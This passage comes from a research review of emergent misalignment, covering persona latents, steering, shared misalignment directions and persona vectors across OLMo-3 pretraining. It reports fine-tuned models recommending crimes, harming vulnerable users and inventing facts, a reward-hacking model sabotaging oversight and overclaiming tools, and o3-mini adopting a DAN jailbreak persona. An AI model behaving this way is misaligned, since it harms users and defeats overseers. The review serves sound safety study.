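After fine-tuning on human-written code or mathematics, GPT-4o sometimes gave answers that the judge considered misaligned, even when the data was benign. These answers appeared almost entirely in models that had also become incoherent, and latent #10 was not very active. Here the latent helped to distinguish malicious answers from garbled ones that the judge had mistaken for malicious.

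*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) reports a partial replication in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with less clear results. Using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, Arditi and Chen found latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten of them from one layer significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. In Llama, the chosen latents also rose in a model trained on good data, by more than Arditi and Chen expected, so a rise alone could be a false alarm.

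### Reinforcement learning and models without safety training

The wrong answers in the supervised experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up that model's attitude. Reinforcement learning makes this explanation much less likely because it supplies only a score.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers or vulnerable code, and another rewarded good answers or code. Training with the first grader caused emergent misalignment in many of the areas, although it took many more steps to appear than in supervised fine-tuning. One run, on bad health advice, never learned to earn a high reward and showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps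 because the model already has a representation of it.

The written reasoning also changed. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but models rewarded for bad answers sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or AntiGPT. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model presented ChatGPT in its reasoning as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak, and then listed theft and scams.

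However, fewer than a tenth of the reasoning texts mentioned an alternative persona. The autoencoder was built for GPT-4o, so the evidence from o3-mini is limited to what the model wrote and how it behaved. It doesn't show that latent #10 or an equivalent became more active during reinforcement learning.

To test whether emergent misalignment happens because bad data wears away a model's safety training, Wang and colleagues repeated the supervised experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had been trained to answer every request. Its initial misalignment rate was 7%, about half of which came from recommending suicide to users with ordinary problems. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal model. Erosion of refusals can't explain this result, because the helpful-only model had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

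Safety training did help under reinforcement learning, where the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. That seems plausible, because the grader can reward fewer harmful answers if the model rarely produces them.

### Mixing good and bad data

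A developer is more likely to train on a dataset with some bad examples than on one that is entirely bad. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones, which were either insecure code or subtly incorrect health advice.

| Measure | Health advice | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad data at which latent #10 had clearly risen | 5% | 5% |
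| Share at which mild misalignment appeared | About 25% | About 75% |
| Misalignment rate when all the data was bad | About 62% | About 18% |

When 300 of the 6,000 examples (5%) were bad, misalignment was still at or near 0%, but latent #10 had risen substantially for both bad health advice and insecure code. A developer who ran only the standard test would have seen nothing wrong until the dataset contained around 1,500 examples of bad health advice or 4,500 of insecure code. This is probably the paper's best evidence for using internal measurements as a warning.

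"Early warning" can be misleading here, though, because each point comes from a separate model that had finished training on a particular mixture. The experiment shows that the latent responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does, but it can't show that the latent rises earlier within a single training run.

Part of the gap also comes from how the two are measured. The judge grades answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and only grades of 4 or 5 count as misaligned, so a small shift in tone may leave the rate at zero. An average activation has no cut-off. On a wider set of tests, models trained on the code mixtures began to write vulnerable code before they became broadly misaligned, so more sensitive behavioural tests might have caught the problem sooner.

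Another model provides stronger evidence for internal monitoring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in which code gets around its tests, for instance by skipping them or hardcoding the answers. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The latent was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

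In further tests, the reward-hacking model removed or weakened safety oversight in 45.7% of the scenarios that gave it the chance, compared with 22.9% for the honest model. It also confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6%. Latent #10's activation was a valid warning, but it didn't identify the problem. Steering with this latent increased oversight sabotage and the invention of facts, but not deception about tools. Steering with a separate latent, which is active when one character lies to another, was more effective at producing that deception.

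### The assistant persona latent

The four-step method considers only latents whose activation rises. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Many of the influential latents in this group were most active on advice, explanations or answers to questions, which is roughly what GPT-4o was trained to produce.

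The latent that fell furthest, #-1, was also the most effective at restoring good behaviour. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while the other restorative latents made answers less coherent. It activates strongly on the marker that opens each assistant turn and on explanatory writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona latent.

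Adding many of the assistant-related latents to a misaligned model improves its behaviour, but subtracting them from a normal model does little to make it misaligned. The toxic and sarcastic latents can cause misalignment when added and reduce it when subtracted. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as causing bad behaviour and the assistant features as protecting against it. On this view, bad training both strengthens a harmful persona and weakens the default one.

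Steering adds a fixed amount of #-1 at every token, 0.4 times the typical activation size, rather than returning the latent to its original level. A strong enough push towards the assistant's usual tone might therefore suppress misalignment even if the fall in #-1 had not caused it. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where strengthening a latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical data. The finding is therefore not unique to GPT-4o, although this experiment has the same limitation.

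### The persona account

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining because the text contains many kinds of speaker. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a competent assistant to give bad medical advice, so strengthening such a character raises the probability of the bad answers and lowers the training loss. The character's other habits then also appear in conversations unrelated to medicine.

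If strengthening the toxic persona helps the model fit bad data, steering the original model with latent #10 should lower its loss on that data before any fine-tuning. Steering lowered the loss on every wrong-answer dataset and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, the change in loss also distinguished wrong datasets from correct ones fairly well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification.

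So using the toxic persona is an easy way to reduce the loss. It is harder to establish whether training reduces the loss this way, because other changes might reduce it by more, and the main comparison covers only the model before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did track the latents while they retrained misaligned models on benign data, and the activation of latent #10 fell as behaviour improved.

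A more serious difficulty is that no single latent reproduces the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues scored each steered and fine-tuned model on a range of misconduct:

| Behaviour | Steered with #10 | Steered with #31 (sarcasm and satire) | Trained on obviously wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal recommendations | 54% | 43% | 96% | 14% |
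| Inventing facts | 16% | 81% | 100% | 68% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34% | 59% | 88% | 22% |

A model steered with the toxic persona will recommend crimes but makes no more factual errors than the original model, whereas the health model will recommend crimes and also makes more factual errors. This might be because several personas are active together, or because the model learns to be wrong separately from learning to be malicious. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activate different combinations of latents, but they didn't show that any combination produces both behaviors.

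#### A latent that the comparison could miss

Ranking latents by their change in activation may also overlook the most influential ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a method that needs only the misaligned model. They took prompts to which it sometimes gave good answers and sometimes bad ones, and estimated how much each latent contributed to a given answer:

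δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation. The first part, including the minus sign, is large if moving the activation along d would make the answer more likely. The second is large if the activation extends much further along d than average. A latent must therefore be both influential and active to score highly. Subtracting its score for a good answer from its score for a bad answer to the same prompt shows which latents contribute more to the bad one.

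On a model trained to give wrong health information, this method found more latents that could steer misalignment than the before-and-after comparison did. The top latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme rhetoric. It was also the top latent in a second model, which validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

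The provocative latent looks more like a style than a character. Training could in principle make a model broadly harmful by making it more extreme, without giving it a villainous persona. Proponents of the persona account can treat provocation as one of that persona's habits, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the account.

#### Whether there is one consistent character

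If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, the model should behave like that character in other ways. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asking each resulting model whether it better matched a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers.

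The insecure-code model also usually rejected its own harmful answers. Given one of its answers and an alternative, it picked its own 14% of the time when that answer was harmful, compared with 97% when it was harmless. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different datasets produce different personas. The result is evidence against the same malicious character appearing every time, but it doesn't rule out a malicious character in this model, since a deceptive villain might also claim to be good.

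In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also became less stable.

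They then measured how many directions the activations for 1,000 personas occupied in Qwen3-235B:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λ values measure the variation along each independent direction. PR is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. Moving every persona the same distance in the villain direction wouldn't change PR. After training on insecure code, PR in the final layer fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code.

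This is modest evidence of something beyond a simple shift. The difference between the two kinds of training averaged only about half a percentage point across all 94 layers, and there was one training run for each. Much of the instability in the questionnaire also appeared after harmless fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente accept that a dark persona and a breakdown of personas could occur together, and note that latent #10 could reflect either.

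#### Dependence on the training method

Results from Qwen2.5 also suggest that training on insecure code doesn't always strengthen the persona. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B on the same code. Low-rank LoRA moved the model along a misalignment direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved it slightly the other way, and 0.3% were misaligned.

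The proposed explanation is that the persona is a useful shortcut when training can make only limited changes to the weights, whereas a model that is fully fine-tuned can learn the narrow task more directly. This can't be a general rule, because Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout and GPT-4o still became misaligned after training on insecure code. But it does suggest that the same data can strengthen a persona or leave it unchanged, depending on the model and training method.

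### Tracing persona features to pretraining text

Latent #10 comes from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so the representation almost certainly predates fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues investigated what kind of text gave rise to it, using four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, instead of with the original model. Changes caused by training on medicine or law should then cancel out. From the latents whose activation rose the most, they chose 126 promising ones, and 25 of these could cause misalignment in an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3, was active on requests to adopt an evil or uncensored persona. Steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen latents from the same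 pool had almost no effect in the three models where they were tested.

To look for the latents' origins, they ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful latents. The documents came from the pretraining data for Olmo 3, because the developers of the four models haven't released their own. Many of the highest-ranked documents described villains, domination or abuse, including fan pages about fictional characters. The documents that most strongly activated the sarcasm latents shared a mocking tone but covered many subjects. Removing a few objectionable topics from pretraining would therefore probably miss some of the relevant text.

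Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a latent increased that latent in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking did find relevant material. But this human-written text produced much less misalignment than synthetic questions and answers did. Even after Vetter and colleagues turned it into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

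Pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents reached only 4.0% at the same learning rate. The villainous content therefore mattered, and something about model-written text, in addition to the format, may have mattered too. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role.

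These results show which documents activate the latents now, and the models may never have seen those particular documents. The results don't show that such text created the latents. To test this, researchers would have to add or remove such text during pretraining and see whether the latents still formed, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do. Finding out when the latents form would also require checkpoints from pretraining, like those Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to track persona vectors.

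## Why different bad datasets produce similar internal changes

Latent #10 became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad health advice, insecure code or wrong answers about car maintenance, although these datasets have little in common as text. If different bad datasets change a model similarly, a monitor built from one dataset might detect the effects of another. Researchers have found similar changes in activations, weights and individual components, but they disagree about how close the similarity is and what causes it.

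### A direction shared between datasets

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the changes directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different narrow datasets, using LoRA adapters as small as rank 1. For each misaligned model, they computed a mean-difference direction contrasting it with the model it started from. According to Nadaf, every pair of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers.

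Soligo and colleagues then removed the direction to see whether the misbehaviour depended on it. Removing the direction found at layer 24 from the activations at every layer reduced one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. They caution that removing one direction can work this well even if the full representation of misalignment has several dimensions.

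A rank-1 adapter pushes its output in a direction nearly orthogonal to the shared direction. The cosine between the two was only 0.04, though in a space of 5,120 dimensions that is about 2.9 standard deviations above what chance would give. Later layers seem to produce much of the similarity. By layer 40, the cosine between the models' difference vectors had risen to 0.42, and Soligo and colleagues conclude that the adapter needs the shared direction to cause misalignment downstream. So two fine-tunes can add different vectors to the residual stream and still end up with similar activations in later layers.

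All these models started from the same released checkpoint, so the similarity between their internal changes could reflect how that particular model is organised. It doesn't show that separately pretrained models would represent misalignment in the same way.

### How close the similarity is

Raw cosines can exaggerate the resemblance, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation has two components, and the first typically varies by 10 and the second by 1. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening corrects for the difference in variation, here by dividing each component by its typical variation, which gives the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

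*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* applies it to directions from Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Code and medicine had the highest cosine, 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Noise doesn't explain these low values, since code directions from independent training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. All six cosines were still above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, so the datasets seem to share something, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

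The removal test also gave a different result. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction from the code model had no such effect. The two studies differ in model size, datasets and training method (the medical model was fully fine-tuned), so it's hard to say why the direction transferred in one but not the other.

Nadaf provides some support for the closer kind of similarity. In three published models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice, the activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of sharing after he removed a component common to them. Randomly generated adapters of matching size scored 0.11. I would not treat either 0.90 or 0.04 as the similarity between bad datasets, because the figure depends heavily on the measure.

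### Shared weights and attention heads

Similar activations could come from quite different changes to the weights. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, therefore compared the weight updates themselves. Updates from different harmful tasks had relatively high cosines and occupied overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. They also blended pairs of models:

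θ(t) = θ₀ + (1 − t)·Δ₁ + t·Δ₂

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two updates, and t runs from 0 to 1. The blended models remained coherent and broadly misaligned, which suggests that the two tasks led to the same region of weight space. But two modest changes to the same weights may average without trouble regardless of what the model learned from each, so the strength of this evidence depends on how pairs of harmless updates behave when blended.

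Deleting weights is a more direct test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights identified from one harmful domain often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another, and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice, and found a misalignment direction in each. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models.

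To test whether the heads mattered, they gave each misaligned model the original model's outputs for its own top five heads:

| Training data | Misalignment rate | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between models also worked fairly well. On fixed answers, a head from another model recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the original effect.

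Haseeb and Tahir probably overestimate the overlap, because they computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. The replacement results don't have this problem, because the models wrote freely, but those results come from only nine prompts.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or about everything, and either solution would fit the data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), measures of efficiency and stability in that comparison showed that the general solution, bad advice about everything, is much easier to reach. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment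 persona* summarises the same result by saying that the general solution has lower loss and greater stability.

A toy example shows why gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss fastest, would prefer such a solution. Let g be the amount of the general change and n the amount of the narrow one, and suppose that a unit of g does three times as much to fit the data:

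L = ½(1 − 3g − n)²

1. At the start, both are zero. The loss falls three times as fast along g as along n, so the first step changes g three times as much.
2. The ratio stays the same at every later step, because both changes are reducing the same remaining error.
3. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. The general change now accounts for 0.9 of the fit and the narrow change for 0.1.
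4. Nothing reverses this. The data contains only financial questions, so the loss doesn't register bad answers about anything else.

Stability may also favor the general solution. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, which makes the updates noisy. If small changes to the weights degrade the narrow solution more than the general one, training will tend to drift away from the narrow solution even after reaching it.

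If this argument is right, a developer who wants only the narrow behaviour has to change the training objective. One option is KL regularization, which penalizes the model when its answer probabilities differ from those of a safe reference model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* evaluates this and three other methods, partly by whether they prevent broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind.

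Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a better solution without changing the objective. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to move the model out of its current solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. Apparent differences shrank as they asked the models more questions, and no schedule led to a meaningfully better solution. This result fits the argument, but the test is weak because every run used the same objective.

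*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports the slope of the loss along the persona direction at the start of training in Qwen2.5-32B. For insecure code, the slope was −0.52, where a negative value means that moving toward the persona improves the fit. Along a random direction, it was about zero. But secure code gave a slope of −0.37 along the persona direction, even though training on it doesn't make the model misaligned, so most of the slope isn't due to the code being insecure.

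Models do not always learn the general solution. Full fine-tuning of the same model on insecure code taught it to write vulnerable code but caused almost no broad misalignment. In Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate of insecure code, to about 21%, while the rate of broad misalignment was 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control.

### Overlapping features as an alternative to a persona

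Efficiency doesn't explain why the general change is easy to make. On the persona account, it is easy because the model already has a character that gives bad advice of every kind. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't involve a character in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*.

Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, just as three arrows on a sheet of paper can't all be at right angles to each other. Features that often occur together in pretraining text may end up with similar directions, and training that strengthens one will then partly strengthen the others.

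In symbols, suppose that the gradient pushes an activation a distance ε along the direction d₁ of a feature that helps with the training data. The projection onto a harmful feature's direction d₂ then changes by

ε(d₁ · d₂)

If the cosine between a harmful feature's direction and the intended change is 0.3, the harmful feature gains 0.3 for every unit of the intended change, and it gains nothing if the two are perpendicular. Different bad datasets would produce similar changes because the features they strengthen are close in direction to some of the same harmful features.

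Minegishi and colleagues found that the proximity of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. But Nadaf points out that they present the gradient derivation as an intuition and did not measure any gradients. They also assume that the same dictionary of features describes the model before and after fine-tuning, which may not hold if training rotates the features.

In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more similar where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning, at least at the last token. Overlap therefore seems to affect which other prompts the training influences. This result doesn't favour superposition over a persona as the explanation, because a shared character could also explain the similar shifts.

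### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two accounts are partly compatible. A villain's habits occur together in text, so the features for those habits may well lie close together, and a "persona" might be just a cluster of these features. The accounts differ over whether the model infers something about who is speaking, beyond the overlap between individual features.

One way to test this is to hold the content fixed and change only what it implies about the speaker. Nadaf did this by calculating the first training step on the insecure-code data and on its educational control, which contains identical code. The insecure version moved the model further toward misaligned answers than the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. This favours the persona account, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and it didn't carry over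 to behaviour. After training, the educational models gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time and the insecure ones 1.8–5.2%. Superposition could also explain the difference, if a different request activates different features even when the code is the same.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on answers written in a particular character with training on answers that were merely incorrect. According to Nadaf, the in-character answers caused stronger misalignment that transferred more widely. The persona account predicts this result. Superposition could explain it only if the in-character answers also activated features closer to the harmful ones, which researchers could check by measuring the cosine similarities between the features.

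The most informative experiment would vary how close a dataset's features are to harmful ones independently of the character the dataset implies. If two datasets implied equally malicious speakers but differed in this distance, the closer dataset should cause more misalignment if superposition explains the effect, and the same amount if the persona alone does. Measuring the gradient along each feature during training would show whether harmful features grow in proportion to their overlap with the trained ones. If they rose together regardless of overlap, a common cause such as a persona would be more likely.

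### Whether LoRA causes the effect

An early suggestion was that the training method is responsible. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) proposed that LoRA has too little freedom to build a new skill, so it amplifies an existing misaligned persona that would write insecure code anyway. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because a very low-rank adapter would learn too little to matter and a very high-rank one could learn the task directly.

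Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with adapters of 18 different ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each rank. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, while misalignment peaked around rank 50. But the rate was only about 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where it should have disappeared under the hypothesis. Because of memory limits, Cundy stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192, so the largest adapters differed in more than their size.

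*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found a different relationship between adapter rank and misalignment in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The misalignment rate was highest at rank 1, at 10.4%, and fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In the 7B and 14B models, it stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. In both studies, large adapters caused less misalignment than some smaller ones, but the results for the smallest adapters differed.

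LoRA's constraints can't be necessary, however. Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o models became misaligned under full fine-tuning, and so did Qwen2.5 models trained on bad advice:

| Training data (full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B) | Rated explicitness of harm | Slope of the loss along the persona direction after training (size) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
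| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The explicitness of the harm doesn't predict the misalignment rate, but the slope correctly orders all four datasets by misalignment rate. This is suggestive at best, because a perfect order would arise by chance one time in 24, and each misalignment rate averages only two training runs, one starting from the base model and one from the instruction-tuned model.

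The study's explanation keeps Cundy's idea for tasks that are unlike anything the misaligned persona already does. If a task is close to what the persona does, as bad medical advice may be, training will strengthen the persona under either method. The relevant constraint seems to be on the update's structure rather than its size. When large weight changes were penalised during full fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment never rose above 1.12%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code.

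This explanation is weakest in its notion of distance. Direct measurements gave nearly the same distance for medical advice and code, and nobody has measured the distance in GPT-4o, where full fine-tuning on insecure code did cause broad misalignment. Calling code "close" in GPT-4o and "far" in Qwen2.5-32B fits both results, but those labels were chosen after the results were known.

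## Persona vectors across the pretraining of OLMo-3

If narrow fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already has, that character must have formed earlier. OpenAI's toxic persona latent is evidence that this happens during pretraining, but doesn't show when. Moskvoretskii and colleagues investigated the timing using 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. They could already extract working persona vectors from the third checkpoint, at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. They conclude that pretraining creates personas and post-training only makes them stronger or weaker. Their data supports the early origin much more strongly than the limited role for post-training.

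### Extracting a persona from a base model

Chen and colleagues' method uses system prompts, which a base model hasn't learned to follow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced them with third-person descriptions of a man called Alex. In one description for the evil persona, Alex wants to cause suffering, and in the opposite description he has a strong ethical compass. The model then continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

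The researchers studied four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each one, they combined 20 sentence openings with five pairs of descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations, and only those that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence counted. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91% of comparisons, but these were easy cases that paired a continuation with a trait score below 20 with one that scored above 70.

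They tested a vector by adding it to the activations while the model continued 20 new openings, ten times each, with no description of Alex's character. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the average trait score.

After 21 billion tokens, for example, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by making things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that he would have to kill his competitors. The score therefore describes a character in a story, and a base model that writes a crueller Alex has not necessarily itself become more inclined to harm anyone.

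### When usable vectors appear

| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| 8.4 billion | Trait absent | Incoherent | Incoherent | Trait absent |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | Trait absent |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
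| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion (end) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

The numbers are the effects of steering each checkpoint with its own vector. As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions and with vectors built from the same continuations after shuffling the labels. Neither control raised the trait scores much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

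The researchers describe evil as saturating by about 12 billion tokens, which is slightly too early. The effect roughly doubled between 12.6 and 29.4 billion tokens, then fluctuated between about 10 and 20 points. It still levelled off within the first 0.5% of pretraining. The sycophancy results are much noisier, with no significant effect at four of the checkpoints between 21 and 84 billion tokens. The test used only 20 openings, so differences between neighbouring checkpoints probably mean little.

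Steering never raised the humour score by more than 9 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour requires language skills the model is still acquiring. But they also steered humour less strongly than the other traits (0.3 times the typical activation length, compared with 0.5) and at a later layer, so the smaller effect doesn't by itself show that the model represents humour less well.

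Extraction needs coherent text that shows the trait, so 12.6 billion tokens is only an upper bound on when the direction for evil emerged. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model wrote coherently enough under the evil description, but the judge didn't rate its portrayal of Alex as evil enough. The direction might already have existed by then.

Researchers could get around this by running text written by a more capable model through the early checkpoints and comparing their activations. *The Assistant Axis* similarly ran answers written by the finished Gemma 2 27B assistant through the base model, and found that the main directions separating different characters were nearly identical in the two models. However, directions from an early checkpoint might only separate violent vocabulary from polite vocabulary, so researchers would still need to test them by steering.

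"Early" is also relative to a very long training run. Thirteen billion tokens is roughly the length of 100,000 books.

### How the vectors change during pretraining

The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far above chance, but most of the direction has yet to form. The similarity rises steadily, and the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints come early. Some of the initial difference may be noise, because fewer continuations pass the filter at weak checkpoints, which makes the averages less precise.

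A cosine of 0.3 is less surprising given how much the vectors depend on the kind of text used to extract them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the final base model, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues in which he speaks and short stories. The cosines between them were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised evil scores on average across the three kinds of test. Replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash made much less difference, with cosines of at least 0.93 between matching vectors. Many directions seem able to make a model write an evil character, so "the evil direction" is a simplification.

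The content of the traits changed too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in the persona's development. Sycophantic continuations became more likely to address a problem directly. These are changes in what the model writes when prompted to show a trait, and could partly reflect improvement in its writing ability.

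### Steering the finished assistant with early vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used vectors from pretraining to steer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the post-trained model. This is their main evidence that personas carry over from pretraining instead of being created in post-training.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.09 | +4.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | No vector |
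| 210 billion tokens | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 |
| 2.97 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| 6.08 trillion tokens | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

The first evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but it raises the score by less than a tenth of a point out of 100, which is too small to matter in practice. The early sycophancy vector has a noticeably larger effect. The impoliteness vectors have no significant effect on the finished assistant until those extracted at almost 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

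So early persona vectors still steer the finished model toward sycophancy, but they barely steer it toward evil and don't steer it toward impoliteness. Pretraining can produce vectors that steer their own checkpoint long before it produces vectors that steer the assistant. The directions that matter in the assistant may depend more on the next few trillion tokens than on the first 13 billion.

### The effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

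Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3-7B after each stage of post-training with a vector extracted at that stage, and also with vectors from pretraining. In the figures below, the base model's vector is the one from the end of pretraining.

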